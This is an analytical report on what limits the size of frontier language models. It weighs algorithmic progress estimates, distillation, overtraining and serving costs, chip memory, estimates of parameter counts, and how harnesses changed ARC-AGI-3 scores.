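Gundlach and colleagues may also understate scale dependence by counting mixtures of experts as a constant gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one at 7× for 10²² FLOP and the other at 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

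A single annual rate of progress is hard to interpret because efficiency gains can depend on scale. Suppose a developer invents nothing and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. Its measured efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But it stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer, so measured progress is zero. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the rate depends on the reference algorithm, and that rapid progress relative to an old algorithm doesn't guarantee any progress relative to current models.

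Published estimates differ for several other reasons. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects many estimates, including a 2025 update by Ho and colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Patel and Han (2026) give a much lower one in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, based on training small models with representative methods and data from each year.

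| Estimate | What it covers | Annual gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3× (range 1.5 to 64×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | About 6× (range 2 to 50×) |
| MIRI | Catch-up including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small runs | About 2.1× |
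| Patel and Han | Pre-training at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The high estimates measure catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed to match existing performance falls. They include post-training and recent reasoning models, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Developers catching up can also learn from the outputs of models that already perform at that level, so catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

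These estimates also rest on few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with an estimated fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times. Statistical models that use more data avoid this problem but need other assumptions, for example that every company has equally good algorithms at any given time. Companies may also tune later models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's best guess, with all training included, is a gain of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

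Patel and Han's low figure shows how much of the efficiency gain remains when compute stays small. They combined methods from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025 with public training data from the same years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data alone had made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods alone had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44×, but together they gave only about 15×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap.

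Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing failures in long training runs on many chips and by easing limits on memory and speed. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses most of that benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection matters more for small models, because large ones have enough capacity to absorb poorer text. Forethought cites a study with a similar finding, that filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough.

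### What small models owe to large ones

The small models that Hooker uses as evidence against scaling benefited from techniques such as distillation, which needs a large model to start from. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Distillation still saves compute for anyone who starts from an existing model, and the total saving grows with each further small model. The compute behind synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, often goes uncounted in the same way.

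Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce abilities that a model already has. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can match the result with less, but as Epoch AI points out, it does not make another run of 10²⁵ FLOP any better than the original. On this view, small models can stay close to the frontier with less compute, but advancing it requires a larger model.

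GPT-4.5, the very large model that OpenAI withdrew within months, may also have contributed more than its short release suggests. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its later reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. If so, a model that was too expensive to serve still justified part of its cost by helping to train a cheaper one, and customer usage data would not show that contribution.

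This dependence is only partial, however. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data came mostly from better selections of ordinary web pages, and they did not test synthetic data. A teacher model also doesn't have to be larger than its student. A fixed model can produce better answers than usual if it thinks for a long time, or makes many attempts and keeps those that pass a check. Its developer can then train the next model of the same size on those answers. It is not known how far this can go without a larger model, but if it goes far, test-time compute could advance the frontier.

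### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, grants that scaling has worked but doubts that it works efficiently. In his essay for Forethought, he starts with OpenAI's charts for its reasoning model o1, which show accuracy on mathematics problems rising in a straight line with compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step in accuracy multiplies the compute required. Computer scientists usually take exponential compute requirements of this kind as a sign of brute force.

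Ord finds the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues little better. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Problems that computer scientists consider tractable rarely involve powers above 3. By outside estimates, compute grew roughly 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a millionfold increase is more than three such steps.

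That calculation exaggerates the difficulty because it uses the total loss. Less than a tenth of Chinchilla's loss is reducible, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute with the original Chinchilla exponent, and about 1,700 times with the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on different data with a different tokenizer. With these exponents, a 70-fold increase in compute removes between a third and a half of the reducible loss. Returns still diminish steeply, but the steps to GPT-3 and to GPT-4 should each have removed a substantial part of the remaining reducible loss.

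Ord also argues that better algorithms only divide the compute needed by a constant and leave the poor scaling unchanged. That fits the refinements to transformers since 2017, but the transformer itself improved the scaling exponent. With the LSTM's exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 31,000 times the compute, compared with 1,700 for a transformer. Another invention that improved the exponent would make larger training runs more worthwhile, and Ord acknowledges that someone may find one.

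Supporters of larger models also reply, more generally, that small reductions in error can bring large gains on useful tasks. Ord concedes in his essay that real-world effects may scale much better than loss. Financial returns may too, and if they grow faster than spending, a few companies will each invest as much as they can.

Meta's two Llama 3 models offer some support, since they trained on the same data and differ mainly in size. The corrected scaling formula predicts a loss of about 2.02 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.93 for the 70-billion-parameter one, a fall of less than 5%. On the MMLU exam, the larger model gave 43% fewer wrong answers, but it took almost nine times as much compute to train. This evidence covers only one pair of models on one exam, and the losses are predicted rather than measured.

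Cutting errors per step to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long, which strengthens the reply. But this doesn't show how loss affects errors per step. A convincing test would compare both loss and performance on long tasks across models that differ only in size, with the same tools and post-training.

### Whether pre-training still pays

People who build the largest models disagree about what comes next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, was among those who credited scaling laws with the rapid progress of recent years. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and the period from 2026 as another age of research, give or take a few years, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, so it would benefit if ideas came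 to matter more than spending.

Some evidence supports his view. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and it considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms.

An age of research may still need very large computers. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, an algorithm whose advantage grows with compute may look unremarkable in a small test. Forethought argues that larger experiments make such algorithms easier to recognize. A company with little compute could therefore miss one even if its researchers thought of it.

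Pre-training may also determine how much later training can achieve. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model's successful attempts, so the model has to succeed sometimes to learn. Forethought cites studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger models with longer training. If this pattern holds, a company that spends more on reinforcement learning still has a reason to train a larger model first. But nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training, and Forethought regards the evidence as suggestive.

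## The case that deployment hardware decides how large models get

A company that trains a larger model also has to run it, both to serve customers and to generate the model's practice attempts during reinforcement learning. Supporters of the third view argue that developers choose the largest model they can afford to serve, so the hardware that runs models determines how large frontier models get. They therefore see model size and deployment as linked rather than as rivals. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed outside estimates of AI companies' chips and models, has made much of this case. It rests on the compute a model uses over its lifetime and the memory that holds the model while it runs.

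### Paying once for training and daily for service

The recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter leaves out the cost of running the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it. If a model processes T tokens for its users over its lifetime, then:

Lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

The developer chooses a target loss, then finds the model size N and amount of training data D that reach it with the least lifetime compute. Reaching that loss with a smaller model takes more data and a one-time increase in training compute, but saves compute on every token served. Engineers call this overtraining because the model trains on far more data than would minimize training compute.

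Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, makes a convenient example. With all its constants filled in, the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the penalty for limited size is 0.081 and the penalty for limited data is 0.075, for a total of 0.157 after rounding. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, raising it to 0.104. To keep the total at 0.157, the data penalty has to fall to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as much data, or about 3.6 trillion tokens. With half the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens, training takes 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token served, so it saves that much compute after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. A developer who serves ten billion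 tokens a day reaches that point in about eight months.

Halving the model again is a much worse bargain.

| Parameters | Training tokens for equal loss | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens served before it beats the model one row up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 66 trillion |

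Below about 11 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds 0.157, so by this formula no amount of data would let the model match Chinchilla. Demand for service pushes developers towards smaller models, but the training data needed to reach the same loss rises steeply as models shrink. A developer who wants a much lower loss still has to build a larger model.

Sardana and colleagues give similar examples. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens saves 17% of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%. Meta went much further with Llama-3 8B, training it on 15 trillion tokens,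 or almost 1,900 per parameter.

### How much to trust the arithmetic

The payback point is very sensitive to constants that nobody has measured well. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the 35-billion-parameter model needs only 2.6 trillion training tokens and takes 8% less compute to train than the larger one, so it saves compute from the first token served. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the same formula to the smaller Chinchilla training runs, those below 10²¹ FLOP, and gets a data exponent of 0.44 to 0.46 instead of 0.37. With those constants, the smaller model needs 7 to 9 trillion training tokens and saves compute overall only after serving 13 to 19 trillion tokens. All three fits favor the smaller model if demand is high enough, but the demand required ranges from zero to 19 trillion tokens.

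The formula might also have failed altogether for models trained on so much data. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss and errors on a broad set of tests kept falling as the data increased. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the extra data would help in the longest runs. So overtraining probably saves less than such formulas predict. A developer also has to estimate demand before training starts, and if few people use the model, the extra compute is wasted.

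*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that models trained for a very long time can lose more performance when someone later changes their parameters, which matters to any company that plans a lot of post-training. It also warns that efforts to shrink models for cheaper deployment are likely to make this worse.

Test-time compute also complicates the choice of model size. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the calculation to models that attempt each problem many times. A small model can make more attempts for the same compute, and across eight tasks the best model was substantially smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule recommends. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) expects large budgets to favor larger models. He thinks they gain more from added compute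 because a small model may lose coherence over a long text or miss complex patterns. Both claims may be right, since many short attempts are less demanding than one long chain of reasoning. But the experiments supporting small models still need to be repeated at larger scale.

### The memory that holds a model

Inactive parameters in a mixture of experts add almost no computation per token, so memory is what limits their number.

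To produce one token for each user, the chips have to read the model's parameters from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory attached to AI chips. They process many users' requests in a batch, so they can read the parameters once for all of them. Different tokens in a batch need different sub-networks, so nearly all the parameters have to be in HBM even though each token uses few of them. The remaining memory holds the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text the model has already processed for each user. When the parameters leave little room for the cache, only a few requests fit at once, so each reading of the parameters produces only a few tokens.

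A developer can spread a large model over more chips, but the chips then have to exchange intermediate results at every layer. Links within a server or rack are fast enough for this, but links beyond it are much slower. The practical limit on model size is therefore the total HBM of the chips that share fast links. Nesov's rule of thumb is that a model runs efficiently if its parameters fill no more than half of that memory. At one byte per parameter, this gives the following sizes.

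| Hardware | Total HBM | Parameters that fill half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 0.64 TB | 0.3 trillion |
| Server with 8 Nvidia B200 chips | 1.5 TB | 0.75 trillion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | 3 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, 72 chips | 14 TB | 7 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20 TB | 10 trillion |
| Nvidia Kyber rack, in volume from about 2028 | 147 TB | 73 trillion |

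Storing parameters in 4 bits doubles the figures in the last column. Google's newest chips, its seventh-generation TPUs, work in groups of up to 9,216 with 192 GB of memory per chip, so memory capacity hardly limits them. However, not every pair of chips in a group has a direct link.

Larger racks also keep large models reasonably fast. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, which allows about 40 tokens a second for each user. Adding chips does not lengthen that time, because each chip reads only its own share of the model. So a rack of 72 chips can run a far larger model than a server of eight at a similar speed, as long as the links between chips are fast enough.

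Developers can exceed this limit if customers accept the price and speed that the hardware allows. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, too many for an H100-class server at 8 bits, so DeepSeek runs it across many servers. To limit traffic between servers, the company designed the model so that each token goes to at most four of them in training. Erdil calculated in 2024 that even the hardware of that time could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, at 10 to 20 tokens a second and about $3,000 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-4o at the time. He guessed that few customers would pay $3,000, because it is close to the price of hiring a person for the task.

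Memory matters for training too, because reinforcement learning depends on inference speed. If a model runs slowly on the available hardware, its developer can fit fewer training steps into the same amount of time. Companies may then give their smaller models the most post-training, and that alone can make a large model look disappointing in comparison.

### Why frontier models shrank after GPT-4

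Until 2023, neither limit stopped models from growing. OpenAI's largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later. Erdil uses a figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI has never confirmed that figure, and it is higher than the estimates Asterisk reported.

In December 2024, Erdil concluded from speed and price that the best models had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version, reached about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Using a model of serving costs on Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, he estimated that a scaled-down GPT-4 would need to be about an eighth of its original size, or around 200 billion parameters, to match GPT-4o's speed and price. He warned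 that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 60 tokens a second and $15, he guessed 400 billion. Models with published sizes also supported his conclusion. The best open ones at the time, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3, had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters and outperformed the original GPT-4.

He gives four causes. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, which made overtraining and distillation worthwhile. Reasoning models began writing many tokens that users never see, so cheap, fast tokens became more valuable. Developers also adopted Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train smaller models on more data. Finally, they started spending compute on generating training data, which uses up a training budget without enlarging the model.

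Only the demand and the hidden reasoning tokens clearly support the third view. The change in scaling advice would have shrunk models even if nobody had used them, and synthetic data mostly concerns training. Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last, because the change in advice could happen only once and better chips make larger models cheaper to run. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would be larger than GPT-4, but nobody outside the companies can say whether he was right.

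### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 was an attempt to return to larger models. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and withdrew it within months. Many people found it disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

The third view attributes GPT-4.5's failure to the hardware available to run it. Nesov estimates that the model had about 1 trillion active parameters and 6 to 8 trillion in total, which would suit Nvidia's 72-chip racks. OpenAI did not yet have enough of those racks, so it had to run the model slowly and expensively on eight-chip servers and could not give it much reinforcement learning. If this is right, the failure is evidence about the hardware of early 2025 and not about large models. The explanation fits the events well,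 but it starts from a guess about the model's size, OpenAI has not given its reasons, and a badly executed training run would have produced the same result.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5. The publication Transformer calculates that continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would have occupied around half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", since the company also needed its chips to answer users and run experiments. By one estimate, answering users already took 44% of its compute.

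Here deployment limits training directly because both use the same chips. But post-training was also a much cheaper way to improve a model at the time, which has little to do with serving hardware. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said that pre-training was on hold until reasoning caught up, which would make the pause temporary. GPT-5's lower training compute also doesn't prove that it had fewer parameters.

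xAI's Grok 4 shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. Transformer reports that the model had more pre-training than any earlier one but was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspects that xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms with money. Nesov again blames hardware, because xAI gave the model a great deal of reinforcement learning before it had the racks to do so efficiently. Both accounts imply that a company gains little from size without the right algorithms or hardware.

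### Larger models again in 2026

Developers began to talk openly about size again in the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners. OpenAI was preparing a model code-named Spud, which it later released as GPT-5.5. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing Spud as "a new pre-train" and speaking of "big model smell", the impression that a larger model understands a request without a long explanation. Brockman was promoting his company's product, but his remarks do indicate that OpenAI had put more into pre-training.

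Prices rose as well. GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview cost $125. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners, both at $50. That was twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not promise enough capacity to keep Fable 5 in its ordinary subscriptions, and planned to charge subscribers extra for it after two weeks. It kept the $50 price for Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

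A company short of chips has good reason to charge more for a model that uses more of them, so all this fits a return to larger models, though it does not establish one. The price of the Mythos class fell by 60% between April and June, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Either the newer model is much cheaper to run, or Anthropic changed its margin, in which case price is a poor guide to size. Nesov had predicted in April that the price would fall to about $50 by the end of the year, as Google's new chips and Nvidia's GB300 racks became available. It reached that level half a year earlier than he predicted, which is fairly good support for his reasoning about costs but weaker support for any particular parameter count.

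### Estimates of size and how far they could be wrong

Nesov works out sizes from both ends. The hardware a company is receiving suggests the total number of parameters, as in the table of racks above. Training compute suggests the active number. He estimates that a company could have devoted about 300 megawatts of chips to pre-training in late 2025, which over three months at 40% utilization gives around 10²⁷ FLOP. (You had not expected a run of that size before 2027.) If a mixture of experts does best with about 120 training tokens per active parameter, then:

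6 × N × 120N = 10²⁷, so N ≈ 1.2 trillion active parameters

With one parameter in eight active, the total is about 9 trillion parameters. Nesov estimates that Mythos has perhaps 10 trillion, partly because he thinks Anthropic designed it for Google's chips.

Each step in this reasoning is plausible, but the errors multiply. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to its developer, and 49 billion of them, or one in 21, are active. Using that share instead of one in eight would raise the estimate from 9 trillion to 25 trillion. Other people who follow the same hardware closely reach different estimates. Nesov estimates that GPT-5 has 300 to 900 billion parameters, while one of his critics infers from an Nvidia presentation of a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters that the GPT-5 series is about that large.

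*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates model size without relying on hardware, by testing how many obscure facts a model can recall, such as the founding year of a minor university. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, and it can store only about 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, so a model that knows more of them should have more parameters. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, measured this relationship on 93 open models of known size and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. Total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did.

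An early version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found that, contrary to the paper's description, it raised negative scores to zero. This made small models look better and flattened the line used to estimate the size of large ones. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many because several researchers share a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. They don't trust that figure either, and conclude that the method depends too heavily on such choices. Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives only broad ranges, about a factor of three in either direction.

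Estimates for Anthropic's Opus models vary just as widely. One comes from xAI's Musk, who gave a figure without explaining it.

| Estimate by | Model | Total parameters (all estimated) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Opus 4 | 3 trillion | Memory of Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra |
| Musk | Opus | 5 trillion | Not given |
| Li, early version | Opus 4.6 | 5.3 trillion | Recall of obscure facts |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | Opus 4.7 | 1.1 trillion | Same test, corrected |

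Reports of models with 10 trillion parameters deserve even less confidence. In August 2026, Reuters' *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* relayed a *Financial Times* story that ByteDance was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, but Reuters could not verify it. The same story cited industry estimates of 8 trillion for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. At least one of those must be wrong, because Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* includes a rumor that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters, but it also mistakenly attributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI.

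A more basic problem with Nesov's estimates is that he derives model sizes partly from hardware, so they cannot serve as evidence that hardware determines those sizes. Published sizes avoid this circularity. Mistral Large 2, from 2024, used all of its 123 billion parameters for every token. Mistral Large 4 has 8.5 times as many in total but uses 60% fewer per token. One would expect this from the two limits together, as memory grew and developers tried to save compute when serving models. At 8 bits per parameter, the newer model is too large for a server with eight H100s but fits into one with eight B200s.

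Chinese developers have built even larger models. Reuters reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each have 1.6 trillion parameters, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. At 8 bits, Kimi K3 would not fit into either of the eight-chip servers, and even at 4 bits it would nearly fill the larger one. Developers evidently accept some inefficiency when they think a larger model is worth it, so hardware influences model size but doesn't dictate it.

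The market research firm Omdia sees much less growth. It puts the increase in frontier models' parameter counts at only about 5% a year since 2021, after growth of more than a hundredfold in the two years before, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026). Omdia attributes much of the slowdown to agents, which get more of their performance from tools. The rate depends on the models chosen. Between two models whose sizes are public, Google's GLaM, with 1.2 trillion parameters in 2021, and Kimi K3 in 2026, the increase is about 18% a year. Even that is slow compared with the growth of training compute. Parameter counts are no longer rising as fast as they did before GPT-4, and the evidence for a new jump in 2026 comes mostly from closed models.

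Li's data suggest a reason developers would still want more parameters. Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, and Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed this under every variation they tried. Improved training has made small models much better at reasoning and following instructions but, on this test, has not let them store more facts. A developer can give a small model a search tool instead, but knowledge the model needs while it reasons may be harder to replace. A mixture of experts with many inactive parameters can hold that knowledge with fairly little extra compute, provided there is enough memory.

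### Hardware built for a single model

If memory limits model size, one radical response is to build the parameters into the chip so that they never have to be moved out of memory. The start-up Taalas has permanently wired one model, Llama 3.1 8B, into its HC1 chip. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Foundation Models* that the chip produces around 10,000 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times as fast as GPUs running the same model, with a tenth of the power. Another proposal, the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, would encode parameters in the routes of a chip's metal wires. Its designers predict that it would be about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs.

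Fixing the parameters in hardware solves only part of the problem, because the KV cache changes with every request and even a hard-wired chip has to store and move it. Wright and colleagues therefore propose devices in which physics carries out nearly the whole calculation. Their main example is a block of glass whose fine internal structure bends light pulses in a pattern equivalent to a neural network. Each parameter takes up about one cubic wavelength, so at a wavelength of one micrometer, a liter of glass would hold 10¹⁵ parameters, about a thousand times as many as today's large models have.

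They consider models of 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁸ parameters plausible on such hardware but impractical on ordinary hardware. At 8 bits each, 10¹⁸ parameters take up an exabyte, and reading them once over a one-terabit-per-second link would take about 90 days. These calculations are rough, and nobody has built such a device at close to the necessary scale.

A software update also cannot replace a hard-wired model. Wright and colleagues suggest manufacturing a new version about once a year, to match the pace of major releases, but Anthropic moved from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 within about two months in 2026. A customer who bought the hardware in April would have owned an outdated model by June, although that might not matter for routine work.

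Most importantly, the proposal covers only inference. Developers would first have to train the model, on conventional chips or in some other way. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model that uses all of its 10¹⁵ parameters for every token would take 1.2 × 10³² FLOP, about 120,000 times as much as a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. If serving models became cheap enough, the cost of training would replace deployment hardware as the limit on model size.

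## How much a fixed model gains from tools, context and thinking time

A company that can't afford to train or serve a larger model can still let its existing model think for longer, give it tools, keep better records for it or run it many times on the same task. None of this changes the model's parameters, so comparing the same model under different conditions is the most direct test of the claim that better deployment brings large gains.

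### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It predicts each token from the text so far, including the steps it has already written, so it can split a problem into parts, build on an earlier result, or start again after a mistake. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so the model uses more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens. Many developers let users choose a level of reasoning effort, from none or low to max.

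Some of the clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) lists the official results as of February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 43.3% of the puzzles at high effort, for $1.39 each, and 52.9% at extra-high effort, for $1.90 each, a gain of almost ten points for 37% more money. GPT-5.2 Pro, a version that uses more computation, solved 54.2% for $15.72 each, which is 1.3 points more than GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort for about eight times the cost.

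Returns usually diminish in this way. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as thinking time increases. The o1 charts discussed earlier also show diminishing returns.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, tests whether an AI can learn from experience. The model plays unfamiliar games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells without instructions, so it has to find out by trial what its moves do and how to win. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, give the scoring formula for each level:

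Level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Later levels count for more. A model that needs twice as many actions as a typical human scores 25% on that level, so a low score can come from unsolved levels or from extra actions. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on unpublished games using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and replace older material in long conversations with a condensed version (compaction). The table shows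 results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
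| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The scores most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At max effort, changing the harness raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. At high effort, it raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost by more than half.

An experiment OpenAI published in July shows how a harness can make so much difference. OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8% in the official test. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation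 exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of deleting them, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way. In cases Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Better memory also made long reasoning almost unnecessary. Between no reasoning and max effort, Astra's score rose by only two points with the Provider Adapter, compared with 27 points with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at max effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

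Max effort in the Standard harness cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because a model that plans badly makes more moves and each batch of moves requires another request. Oddly, the Standard score was lower at low effort than with no reasoning. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure because every model gets the same interface, and it thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI published its July experiment, ARC Prize cited fairness as its reason for avoiding provider-specific settings. Many news stories, including one from TNW, then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points,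 more than the 36 points that the Provider Adapter added at max effort. The newer model therefore contributed more than the better harness. However, OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size or training compute, so the 55-point lead is not evidence for larger models in particular.

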